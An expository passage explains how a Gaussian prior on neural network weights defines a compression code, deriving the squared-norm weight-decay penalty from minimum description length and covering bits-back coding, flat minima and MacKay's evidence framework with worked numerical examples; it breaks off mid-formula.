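# Gaussian priors on neural network weights as compression codes: when a smaller weight norm means a shorter description

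## How can a probability distribution over weights be a code?

A Gaussian prior on the weights of a neural network is a bell-shaped probability distribution over their possible values, fixed before training starts. Statisticians usually read it as a belief that weights near zero are plausible and very large ones are not. In information theory, the same distribution also defines a code for writing the weights down in bits, in which more probable values get shorter descriptions. A network with small weights therefore takes fewer bits to describe. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a theory of statistical inference from the late 1970s, the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Together, these ideas offer a reason why keeping the weights small might help a network predict data it has not seen.

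### Networks, overfitting and weight decay

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of the ten digits. The architecture (the layout of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps) is fixed, and the weights determine which function the network computes. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. In gradient descent, the standard method, each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples.

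A low training loss does not guarantee good predictions. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with no error, but it overfits: it follows the random scatter of those points and typically misses new points from the same source by a wide margin. A third-degree polynomial with some error on the original points predicts the new ones better. The difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data is called the generalisation gap.

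One common remedy is to keep the weights small. The squared norm of a network is the sum of the squares of all its weights, so a toy network with the weights 3, −1 and 2 has a squared norm of 14. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the rule, which goes back to Hanson and Pratt in 1988, as

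new w = (1 − λ) × w − α × gradient of the loss,

where α is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With plain SGD this is the same as adding λ/(2α) times the squared norm to the loss. The gradient of that penalty for a single weight w is (λ/α) × w, and a step of size α along it removes exactly λw. The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by the size of its past gradients. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they would under true decay. It also fails for SGD with momentum, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025).

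Weight decay is still routine in training large language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that it reduces overfitting on the training data, among several other effects. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) deliberately made overfitting likely by training billion-parameter models for 96 passes over the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Without weight decay, the loss of the ordinary left-to-right models on held-out text became much worse. The coding argument is one attempt to explain why small weights should help.

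### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, a codeword, to every possible message. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends without any separators. Here are two prefix codes for the same four symbols:

| Symbol | Fixed-length code | Variable-length code | Length of the variable codeword | 2^(−length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
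| a | 00 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 01 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| c | 10 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| d | 11 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

Under the variable-length code, the string 011010 can only mean a, c, b.

A prefix code has room for only a few short codewords. Once the symbol a has the codeword 0, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. The Kraft inequality gives the exact limit. In any prefix code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1. Roos, in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, proves it with coin flips. If you flip a fair coin, write down 0 or 1 each time, and stop as soon as the flips spell a codeword, the chance of ending on a particular codeword of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). Since no codeword begins another, these outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their chances add up to at most 1.

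Non-negative numbers that add up to 1 form a probability distribution. (If they add up to less, the remainder can go to an imaginary outcome that never occurs.) Every prefix code therefore defines a distribution, in which a message with a codeword of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ). Conversely, every distribution has a prefix code in which a message of probability p has a codeword of length −log₂ p, rounded up to a whole bit. The fixed-length code in the table corresponds to four equally likely symbols, and the variable-length code corresponds to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

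If the symbols occur with those unequal frequencies, the variable-length code needs 1.75 bits per symbol on average, against 2 for the fixed-length code. If all four are equally common, it needs 2.25, so the fixed-length code is shorter. The code that matches the true frequencies is always the shortest on average. A code built from the wrong distribution still decodes perfectly but uses more bits on average. Grünwald stresses this point because it means that using a code involves no claim about where the data came from. We can therefore code trained weights with a Gaussian without believing that they follow one.

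Rounding up to whole bits is inefficient for very probable symbols. A symbol of probability 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this by coding a long message as a whole. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and repeats this until the message ends. The width of the last interval equals the probability p of the whole message, and a binary fraction that singles out an interval of width p needs about −log₂ p digits. The overhead is only a bit or two per message, regardless of length, so researchers ignore rounding and work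 with fractional code lengths. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

### Training losses as code lengths

Training losses turn out to be code lengths already. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine Alice, who has a set of inputs and their labels, and Bob, who has only the inputs. Suppose for the moment that both hold the same network, and that it gives a probability p(y | x) to each possible label y of an input x. Alice can then send all the labels in

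−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, to within one bit for the whole set. This sum is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classification.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Without a network, Alice can do no better than treat the ten digits as equally likely, which takes 3.32 bits per label and 199,000 bits in all. With a network that always gave the right digit 99% probability, she would need 0.0145 bits per label, or about 870 bits. If the network is confidently wrong and gives the right digit a probability of only 0.001, that label takes 10 bits, as many as nearly 700 of the good predictions. The same formula applies to language models, with the next token in place of the label, so lowering a language model's loss is the same task as improving it as a text compressor. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out the language-model version.

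When the network predicts a quantity instead of a category, the usual loss is the squared error, and it too has a coding interpretation. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, worked it out in 1993. The sender transmits the residual, the difference between the correct value d and the network's output y, and the receiver adds it to the output to recover d. An exact real number would take infinitely many digits, so the sender rounds each residual to a grid of spacing t. Suppose the two have agreed to code residuals with a Gaussian of mean zero and standard deviation σ, much wider than t. The probability of a grid value is then roughly the height of the bell curve there times t, and the cost in nats is

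−ln t + ln σ + ½ ln 2π + (d − y)² / (2σ²).

With t and σ fixed, the first three terms are the same for every network, and only the last, the squared error divided by 2σ², depends on the prediction. If σ = 1 and t = 0.01, encoding takes 5.5 nats when the prediction is perfect and 2 nats more when it is off by 2. The weights that minimise the squared error therefore also minimise the code length. Choosing a loss amounts to choosing a code for the residuals, because a different agreed distribution gives a different loss. A Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian and gives the absolute error.

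### Sending the network as well

So far we have assumed that Bob already has the trained network. In reality he cannot train it, because he lacks the labels, so Alice has to send it. The network can be much larger than the data it compresses. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. But at two bytes per weight the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, and including it brings the total to 1,408.9% of the original size. Blier and Ollivier make the same calculation for image labels. A network with a million weights, at 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to send the labels of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images in ten classes) without a network.

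The two-part code puts both costs into one sum. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on an architecture and on a code for the weights, and both have the inputs. The sender trains the network on the full set of examples, sends the weights w, and then sends the labels, coded with the probabilities that the trained network gives them. The receiver decodes the weights, rebuilds the network, runs it on the inputs, obtains the same probabilities and uses them to decode the labels. The total is

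L(w) + L(labels | inputs, w) = L(w) − Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(w) is the code length of the weights and p_w is the network with those weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, define the two-part code length as the smallest value of this sum over all settings of the weights. They read L(w) as a penalty on complexity: extra bits spent on the weights have to pay for themselves through savings on the labels. Suppose one network needs 400 bits for its weights and 1,000 for the labels, while another needs 900 and 600. The second fits the data better, yet its total is 1,500 bits against 1,400, and the first is the better description. When two networks fit equally well, L(w) alone decides between them.

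The message length excludes anything the sender and receiver already share. They share the inputs, because the task is to predict labels rather than compress images. They also share the architecture, although Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a shared architecture already favours some hypotheses over others. The weights must be rounded to a grid, like the residuals, because no code has a codeword for every real number.

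The MDL principle tells the statistician to choose the model with the smallest total description length. It began with Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). He observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model one assumes for it, and he proposed choosing both the model's structure and its parameter values to minimize that number. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits his paper with the name MDL and the two-part code for parametric models. In 1968, Chris Wallace and David Boulton had already published the minimum message length principle, which is similar in practice but rests on a different philosophy. Rissanen was partly inspired by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so MDL replaces the programming language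 with more limited codes whose lengths one can work out.

### The code comes before the data

Grünwald argues that the only reasonable code for the labels has lengths −log₂ p, because any other choice can lead MDL to the wrong model even in the simplest cases. He finds no such rule for the weights. The same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so the method risks becoming arbitrary.

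A short description is evidence of a real pattern only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the data. In the worst abuse of this rule, the sender trains a network until it has memorised every label, and only then agrees with the receiver that the single bit 1 stands for those weights. The description length falls to almost nothing because the agreement now carries the information about the labels, and the network is as useless on new data as before. Grünwald illustrates the rule with fair coin tosses. A code designed after the tosses can shrink any sequence to one bit, but the chance that a code fixed in advance compresses the sequence by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, however long the sequence is.

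The sender may still adapt the code to the data, provided that the message also includes the adjustments. Hinton and van Camp use the term "coding prior" for the distribution with which both sides code the weights. In one version of their method, theaptness of this prior improves during training because its mean and variance adapt, and they don't count the bits needed to send these two numbers. The omission is harmless for a network with thousands of weights, but it would not be if the number of adjustable settings approached the number of weights.

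Fixing the code in advance prevents cheating but leaves open which code to fix. With enough data, the choice hardly matters. Grünwald reports that, for a wide variety of models, two-part MDL eventually finds the true source under any fixed code that gives it a finite length. This is not assured at realistic sample sizes, and a network with more weights than training examples presumably has far too little data for the choice of code to stop mattering. For example, a code that uses 32 bits for every weight describes a weight of 0 and a weight of 1,000 with the same number of bits. Every setting of the weights then has the same L(w), so the network with the lowest training loss has the shortest description, and MDL gives no reason to prefer small weights. That preference has to come from a coding prior that makes small weights more probable than large ones, such as a zero-centred Gaussian.

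## How does a zero-centred Gaussian code produce the squared-norm penalty?

The calculation that turned the squared error into a code length for residuals also gives the length of each weight's codeword under a zero-centred Gaussian code.

### The cost of one weight

Alice and Bob agree on a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, and on a grid of spacing t, the quantisation width, to which Alice rounds every weight. If t is much smaller than s, the probability of a grid value w is again roughly height times width:

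p(w) ≈ t × 1/(s√(2π)) × exp(−w²/(2s²)).

The codeword for w then has a length of −ln p(w), or

ln(s√(2π)/t) + w²/(2s²) nats.

The first term is the same for every weight. It grows if the grid becomes finer or the Gaussian becomes wider, because there are then more plausible values to distinguish. The second term is proportional to the square of the weight, because the logarithm of a zero-centred Gaussian is a parabola centred at zero.

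With s = 0.1 and t = 0.001, the first term is 5.52 nats, or 7.97 bits, which is the full code length for a weight of zero. A weight of 0.1 takes 8.69 bits, a weight of 0.5 takes 26 and a weight of 1 takes 80. A code that treated all 2,001 grid values from −1 to 1 as equally likely would use 10.97 bits for each. The Gaussian code is shorter than this for weights up to about 0.2 in size and longer beyond that. By the Kraft inequality, any code that is shorter than the uniform one for some of these values must be longer for others.

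### From the code length to weight decay

For a network with d weights, the costs add up to

d × ln(s√(2π)/t) + (squared norm)/(2s²) nats.

The penalty depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so a network with one weight of 1 and 999 weights of zero has the same penalty as a network with 1,000 weights of about 0.032.

Hinton and van Camp add this to the cost of the residuals, which they code with a second Gaussian of standard deviation σ. Once the terms that are the same for every network are dropped, the description length is

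(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) + (squared norm)/(2s²).

Multiplying by 2σ² does not change which weights give the minimum, and it leaves the squared error plus σ²/s² times the squared norm. This is ordinary training with weight decay, where the coefficient is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the data are noisy, σ is large and a given error adds few bits, so it is worth accepting more error for smaller weights. If the prior is wide, s is large, so large weights add few bits and the decay is weak. Earlier experiments by Hinton had shown that weight decay improves predictions on new data, which Hinton and van Camp call "a vindication of this crude MDL approach".

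They don't use the code to set the coefficient, however. They advise trying several ratios and keeping the one that performs best on a validation set of examples held back from training. This is sensible, but the ratio that predicts best isn't guaranteed to give the shortest message.

For classification the data term is the cross-entropy, so there is no σ and the total is simply the summed cross-entropy plus the squared norm over 2s². Training programs usually minimise the average loss over the n training examples, which divides the penalty by n as well. Matching this to the update rule for weight decay given earlier, with learning rate α and decay strength λ, yields

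s² = α/(λn).

Every setting of plain SGD with weight decay therefore implies a coding prior with a specific width s. With 60,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.00005, s is about 0.18. If the training set becomes four times as large and the other settings stay the same, s halves. Keeping the same prior would require dividing λ by four, because the weights are sent only once, no matter how many labels are sent.

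Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the weights is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights times the prior density. The negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant, the sum that Alice minimises. Williams (1994) explains in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior* that minimising the data misfit plus a penalty means finding the peak of the posterior, which is known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. The quantisation width does not affect where the peak is because it adds the same constant for every setting of the weights.

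The grid is not necessary. Grünwald and Roos describe a one-part code that sends the data without first sending any weights. Its length is the minimum of the penalised sum plus a constant that depends on the model and the penalty but not on the data. As long as this constant is finite, the penalised estimate has a coding interpretation without any rounding. For a fixed architecture, the weights that give the minimum are again the MAP estimate. The two-part code is still easier to use for working out how many bits a particular set of weights takes.

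### The exact claim and an example

Suppose that two networks A and B have the same architecture, that Alice codes their weights with the same s and t, and that after rounding they give the labels the same code length. The fixed terms then cancel, and the description of A is longer than that of B by

(squared norm of A − squared norm of B)/(2s²) nats.

We can compare two versions of a network with 1,000 weights, keeping s = 0.1 and t = 0.001 as before. The root mean square of the weights (the square root of their average square) is 0.05 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

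| | Root mean square 0.05 | Root mean square 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 2.5 | 10 |
| Fixed cost of the weights | 7,970 bits | 7,970 bits |
| Norm term | 180 bits | 721 bits |
| Total for the weights | 8,150 bits | 8,691 bits |

The network with the smaller weights takes 541 fewer bits to encode. The norm term makes up 2% of the total in the first case and 8% in the second. Almost all the remaining bits are used to write the weights to three decimal places, and they cancel in the comparison only because both networks need the same number of them.

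If the two networks fit the labels differently, the one with larger weights gives a shorter total description only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than 541 bits. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.001 to 0.99 shortens that label's code by almost 10 bits, so the larger-weight network would have to correct about 55 such confident mistakes.

The squared norm cannot by itself rank networks of different sizes, because each extra weight takes nearly 8 bits even when it is zero. A network with 1,100 weights and a root mean square of 0.05 has a squared norm of 2.75, compared with 10 for the smaller network, but its weights take more bits (8,965 against 8,691). The formula also gives every weight the same quantisation width, although a network may tolerate much coarser rounding in some weights than in others.

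### When the sender chooses the width

So far s has been fixed before training, and a bad guess can make the message much longer. If the weights have a root mean square of 0.1, setting s to 0.2 adds 0.46 bits per weight compared with the best choice, s = 0.1, and setting it to 0.05 adds 1.16 bits. The difference grows as the guess gets worse. An s ten times too wide adds 2.6 bits per weight, while an s ten times too narrow adds 68.

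Alice can avoid this by choosing s after training and sending it first. The best choice minimises

d × ln s + (squared norm)/(2s²),

and setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s² = (squared norm)/d. In other words, s should equal the root mean square of the weights. The second term is then d/2 whatever the weights are, and the norm enters only through the logarithm of s. The part of the code length that still depends on the weights is

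(d/2) × ln(squared norm/d).

A smaller norm still means a shorter code, but the saving now depends on the ratio of the two norms, not their difference. Halving every weight divides the squared norm by four and saves (d/2) × ln 4 nats, or one bit per weight, because the bell curve is half as wide and covers half as many grid values. In the example, the network with a root mean square of 0.05 now takes 7,691 bits. The other still takes 8,691, since s = 0.1 was already the best choice for it. The difference in code length has grown from 541 bits to 1,000. Sending s as a 32-bit number adds 32 bits to each message.

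Averaging over all possible values of s when it is unknown also gives the logarithmic penalty. MacKay does this in *Hyperparameters*, treating every order of magnitude of s as equally likely beforehand, and obtains a penalty of (d/2) × ln(squared norm). Its gradient is that of ordinary weight decay with a coefficient of d divided by the squared norm, so decay becomes stronger as the weights shrink.

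This feedback can shrink values too far. MacKay gives an example with four objects, each with an unknown property, measured as 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8 with noise of standard deviation 1. The prior for the true values is a zero-centred Gaussian whose standard deviation can be anything from 0.1 to 10. The most probable values are sensible: 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4. He then adds four more objects that nobody has measured. This should not affect the first four, but their most probable values shrink to about 0.04 in size. The unmeasured values are zero, because there are no data to suggest otherwise, and they lower the average square. The fitted prior becomes narrower, which shrinks the measured values too, and the adaptive coefficient rises from 0.145 to 79.2. In coding terms, shortening the code for all eight values saves more bits than the poor fit to the four measurements adds.

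MacKay points out that a neural network with many weights that the data barely constrain is in the same position. His remedy is to choose the width by averaging over the possible weights, which in effect counts only the well-determined ones. The four measured values then stay where they were. The fitted-width formula is therefore safer for comparing two trained networks that fit equally well than as a loss to minimise during training. It also falls without limit as the weights approach zero, which no real code length can do. The formula is valid only while s is much larger than t.

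### Entropy and cross-entropy

A third route to the squared norm goes through entropy, the average code length of a random source under the code that suits it best. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, study models that begin to predict well long after they have fitted their training data, and they need a measure of complexity. They start from a theorem about strings whose symbols come independently from one distribution: as such a string gets longer, its expected Kolmogorov complexity per symbol approaches the entropy of that distribution. They then treat the N weights of a network as draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1, rounded to a fine grid, and arrive at

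K ≈ (N/2) × (average of the squared weights) + constant,

where K is the approximate Kolmogorov complexity of the network. N times the average square is the squared norm, so this is the fixed-width formula with s = 1.

The entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 is fixed, because its average square is always 1, whatever weights a particular network has. For the formula to distinguish one network from another, the average must be taken over the network's actual weights while the code remains the one for standard deviation 1. That quantity is a cross-entropy, the average code length when messages drawn from one distribution are encoded with a code designed for another. Using the entropy of a Gaussian whose variance matches the actual weights would instead give the logarithmic penalty of the fitted-width code. The theorem also concerns strings that are random draws, which trained weights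 are not, so a Gaussian code may be much longer than the shortest program for the same weights.

Miller and colleagues note that each of these formulas gives a fair comparison only if what the sender and receiver share in advance contains little information or is the same for all the models. It is the same in their experiments, because they follow one model through training with one prior.

### Does a smaller norm make a network "more compressible"?

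Users of the online forum LessWrong debated the formula around the start of 2022. The post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* had argued that deep learning has no good way of favouring simpler models apart from limiting the number of parameters. A commenter, addressed there as Jacob, replied that regularisation also favours simpler models, and that an L2 penalty (another name for the squared-norm penalty) imposes a Gaussian prior on the weights. The post's author doubted that the penalty makes networks more compressible. Jacob answered that it "obviously" does, since it penalises networks that have high entropy under that prior.

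The author objected that many things once considered obvious have turned out to be false for deep networks, so the claim needs a definition of compressibility and a test, such as whether regularised networks are easier to prune. He also objected that a network with smaller weights takes up just as much disk space and needs just as much computation to run, though he conceded that it is easier to approximate. In his final reply, Jacob said that nobody has to carry out the compression, because what matters is how far the weights could be compressed.

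Whether a smaller norm shortens the description depends on the code. A file of 32-bit numbers uses the same length for every weight, so the two networks in the example take 32,000 bits each, whatever their norms. Under the Gaussian code they take 8,150 and 8,691 bits. Most of the reduction from 32,000 comes from rounding both networks' weights to three decimals, and the norm accounts only for the 541-bit difference between them. An ordinary compression program would not necessarily make the file of the smaller-norm network shorter. Halving a number in the usual floating-point format lowers its exponent by one and leaves its other digits unchanged, so the representable values around the smaller weight are closer together. Halving the weights saves one bit per weight only if that spacing stays the same.

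"Obviously" is therefore fair if it means that a smaller norm gives a shorter message under a Gaussian code fixed in advance, which follows from algebra, but not as a claim about compression in general. For pruning, for example, the post's author suspected that L1, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, would help more than L2, the squared penalty, because L1 drives some weights to exactly zero, where they can be deleted. Williams had shown why in 1994. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the penalty's pull on each weight has to balance the pull of the data. The pull of a squared penalty is proportional to the weight and vanishes at zero, so a weight settles at exactly zero only if the data exert no pull on it there, which is the same condition as without a penalty. The pull of an absolute-value penalty has the same strength however small the weight is, so it holds at zero every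 weight on which the data pull less strongly than that. Gaussian weight decay makes weights smaller, which shortens their description under a Gaussian code, but it doesn't remove them.

### A coding prior need not be a belief

An experiment in *Prior knowledge and overfitting* (Grosse, 2013) suggests that the squared-norm penalty works by preventing enormous weights, and so doesn't depend on the implausible assumption, which the coding argument can seem to make, that the right weights for a task lie near zero. Grosse fitted linear models with 100 weights to artificial data and varied the number of training examples. Without a penalty, the error on new data rose as examples were added, peaked at about 100 examples, and then fell. Near the peak, the model can only just match every example exactly, and the fitting procedure chooses enormous weights to do so. An ordinary squared-norm penalty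 removed the peak.

Grosse then centred the penalty on the exact opposite of the correct weights, so that all the information it supplied was wrong. With few examples, this did worse than no penalty. But it still removed the peak, and it beat the unpenalised fit from that point on. He concludes that for linear regression the penalty encodes knowledge about how the algorithm tends to fail, rather than about where good solutions lie.

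The wrong centre does so little damage because both codes give the correct weights a much shorter description than enormous ones. If the correct weights have a norm term of 1 under the zero-centred code, they have a norm term of 4 under the misinformed code, because they are twice as far from their own opposite as from zero. A set of weights ten times as long has a norm term of 100 under the zero-centred code and between 81 and 121 under the misinformed code, depending on its direction. For this purpose, a coding prior only needs to be roughly right about scale.

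Grosse's experiment concerns linear models, and his later work is more cautious about deep networks. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, including Grosse, write that recent results cast doubt on the traditional L2 explanation of weight decay. They find three mechanisms, and which of them operates depends on the optimiser and the architecture. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that its role in modern networks differs from the regularising effect that classical learning theory describes. These findings don't change the algebra of the code, but they make it less certain that weight decay helps because it shortens the code.

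Even where the coding argument applies, it doesn't require belief in the prior. Grünwald and Roos call the function that replaces the prior in MDL a "luckiness function". It determines which data are lucky, meaning that they give good results from a small sample, and which need a much larger one. In their example, a statistician may use a code that gives short descriptions to models with few variables, hoping that a few variables already predict reasonably well, while being almost certain that a model with many more would predict better given enough data. A Bayesian who uses the same numbers as prior probabilities is committed to more, because a high prior probability means that the model is likely, or at least that acting as if it were true will give the best predictions.

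We can read the zero-centred Gaussian in the same way. Alice may expect the ideal network for her task to have some large weights and still choose a code that favours small ones, because she hopes that a network with small weights will do well enough on the data she has. If no such network does, Bob still decodes every label correctly, but the message is longer.

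## What does the precision of a weight cost?

In the example with 1,000 weights, Alice spent nearly 8 bits per weight on precision to three decimal places and less than one bit on the weight's size. Hinton and van Camp call the uniform grid "a terrible waste of bits". Some weights in a trained network can change a great deal before the outputs change noticeably, so Alice gains nothing by sending those weights as precisely as the rest.

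Alice could give each weight its own grid, but then she would have to send every grid's spacing too. Hinton and van Camp have her send noisy weights instead. Training produces a Gaussian posterior for each weight, with mean m and standard deviation v. The larger v is, the less precisely Alice has to send the weight. A method called bits-back coding makes the message shorter, even though each weight now has two numbers.

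### Bits-back coding

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the architecture, a prior P for each weight, a very fine grid of spacing t and a learning algorithm. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice runs the learning algorithm on the inputs and labels and obtains a posterior Q for each weight.
2. She uses a string of random bits to draw a value w from Q, to within the spacing t.
3. She sends w in the code for P, which takes −ln t − ln P(w) nats.
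4. She sends the labels, coded with the predictions of the network that has the sampled weights.
5. Bob decodes the weights and then the labels. He now has all the data that Alice had, so he runs the same learning algorithm and obtains the same Q.
6. Knowing both Q and w, he works out which random bits Alice used to get from one to the other. They amount to −ln t − ln Q(w) nats.

The bits in step 2 only need to look random. Alice could take them from a compressed file that she wants to send to Bob anyway, and he would receive the file as a by-product. It is therefore fair to subtract them from the cost of the message, which leaves

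ln Q(w) − ln P(w)

nats for the weight. The spacing t has cancelled, so the grid can be as fine as we like. The average of this difference over draws from Q is the KL divergence from Q to P, the expected number of extra nats paid when samples from Q are coded with P.

When s = 0.1, t = 0.0001 and a weight has m = 0.05 and v = 0.05, Alice sends 11.65 bits on average and Bob recovers 11.01 of them, so the net description length is 0.64 bits. If v is 0.001 instead, she sends 11.47 bits but he recovers only 5.37, and the net length is 6.10 bits. The two messages are almost equally long, but the less precise weight has a shorter net description because choosing its value used more random bits, which Bob recovers.

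The scheme requires Bob to reproduce Q exactly. If Alice's training started from random weights, she has to send those too, but Hinton and van Camp note that the same method can send them without increasing the net message length. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves traced bits-back coding to a 1990 paper by Wallace and added that it began as a thought experiment and was later used in a working compression scheme.

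### The norm part and the precision part

For Gaussians, the KL divergence has a simple formula. When w is drawn from Q, the average of w² is m² + v², so sending it in the code for P takes

ln(s√(2π)/t) + (m² + v²)/(2s²)

nats on average. The bits that Bob recovers average ln(v√(2π)/t) + ½ nats. The difference between the two is

½[(m² + v²)/s² − 1 + ln(s²/v²)] nats.

This splits into a norm part, m²/(2s²), which is the familiar weight-decay penalty, and a precision part,

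½[v²/s² − 1 + ln(s²/v²)],

which doesn't depend on m. The precision part is zero when v equals s, because the posterior is then as wide as the prior. Once v is well below s, each further halving adds about one bit. These are the total costs in bits for s = 0.1:

| | v = 0.1 | v = 0.05 | v = 0.01 | v = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 2.61 | 5.92 |
| m = 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 2.79 | 6.10 |
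| m = 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 3.33 | 6.64 |

Doubling m from 0.05 to 0.1 adds 0.54 bits per weight, whereas reducing v from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 5.46. Over 1,000 weights, a network with a root mean square of 0.1 that tolerates noise of 0.05 takes 1,180 bits, and one with a root mean square of 0.05 that tolerates only 0.001 takes 6,103. The first network has a much shorter description even though its squared norm is four times as large. The claim that a smaller norm means a shorter description therefore also requires that the two networks tolerate the same noise in their weights, or at least need the same total number of bits for precision.

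Noise in the weights makes the predictions worse. With a squared-error loss, the expected error on an example is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output, and more noise in the weights raises that variance. Hinton and van Camp train the means and variances of the weights together to minimise the expected code length of the labels plus the KL divergence.

We can see how the balance works out with a simple approximation. Suppose that noise of standard deviation v in one weight lengthens the code for the labels by ½hv² nats, where h is the curvature, a measure of how steeply that code length rises as the weight moves away from its best value. The v that minimises the total then satisfies

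1/v² = 1/s² + h.

With s = 0.1, a curvature of 300 gives v = 0.05, and a curvature of about a million gives v = 0.001. If the curvature h is zero, the data don't constrain the weight, so its best posterior is the prior, with m = 0 and v = s, and encoding it takes no bits. Under the fixed grid, every superfluous weight took nearly 8 bits. Bits-back coding therefore allows a fairer comparison of networks of different sizes than the squared norm does.

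### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is called flat if the weights can move far from it in many directions before the loss rises much, and sharp if they can hardly move. Alice can send the weights at a flat minimum imprecisely without raising the loss much.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method on this idea in the mid-1990s, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They imagine an axis-aligned box around each acceptable set of weights, inside which the training error stays below a tolerated level. If a weight can move by Δ in either direction, they count −log Δ as the number of bits needed to describe it. Their method minimises the training error plus a multiple of the sum of these terms. This penalty resembles the precision part of the Gaussian formula without the norm part, and they consider it an advantage that the method doesn't require choosing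 a good prior for the weights.

In one test, the network had to decide whether the x-coordinate of a point was positive, after training on 200 noisy examples. The noise made an error rate of 9.27% unavoidable. Over ten pairs of runs from the same starting weights, ordinary training exceeded this limit by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points and the new method by at most 0.25. The new method's networks used a single hidden unit, whose input weight was 30 or −30. A unit with such a large weight acts almost like a switch and would presumably behave much the same with a weight of 25. So a flat minimum can have a large norm. Under a zero-centred Gaussian code with s = 0.1, the norm part of a weight of 30 is about 65,000 bits.

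Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also report that their method beat weight decay at predicting the German stock index. This is weaker evidence because the test sets had only 68 or 100 examples.

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) gives theoretical support for the benefit of flatness. It considers a predictor drawn at random from a distribution that favours low training error. Maurer proves that, with high probability, the predictor's generalisation error decreases as the prior volume of all predictors with similar or lower training error increases. Because volume is measured by the prior, the size of the weights still matters: under a zero-centred Gaussian, a region of a given shape has more volume when it lies near zero.

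### MacKay's evidence and the width of the prior

MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) derives the same trade-off from probability theory. It compares models by their "evidence", which is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over the prior for its weights. For a model with one weight, the evidence is approximately the probability of the data at the best-fitting value multiplied by an "Occam factor". If the prior is flat, this factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. For example, if a weight could lie anywhere in a range of 10 and the data narrow this to a range of 0.1, the factor is 1/100, which adds 6.6 bits to the description. A model has a small Occam factor if it works only with finely tuned weights, or if it has many weights that could have taken a wide range of values.

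For a Gaussian prior and posterior, the factor is (v/s) × exp(−m²/(2s²)). In the example with m = v = 0.05 and s = 0.1, it is 0.44, which corresponds to 1.18 bits. The KL divergence accounts for 0.64 of these bits, and the other 0.54 are the extra bits needed to encode the labels because the weight is noisy. If Q is the exact posterior, the length of the bits-back message equals the negative logarithm of the evidence. Any other Q makes the message longer by the KL divergence from Q to the exact posterior.

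MacKay accepts that the log evidence is the length of an ideal message but writes that he "can see no advantage in MDL", because any practical version has to approximate that length. He recommends approximating the evidence directly.

His framework also gives a way to set the prior variance without a validation set. For each weight, or more exactly for each independent direction in weight space, he compares the curvature h with the pull of the prior:

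γᵢ = h/(h + 1/s²).

This number is close to 1 if the data determine the weight and close to 0 if only the prior does. The sum γ is the number of well-determined weights, and the most probable prior variance is

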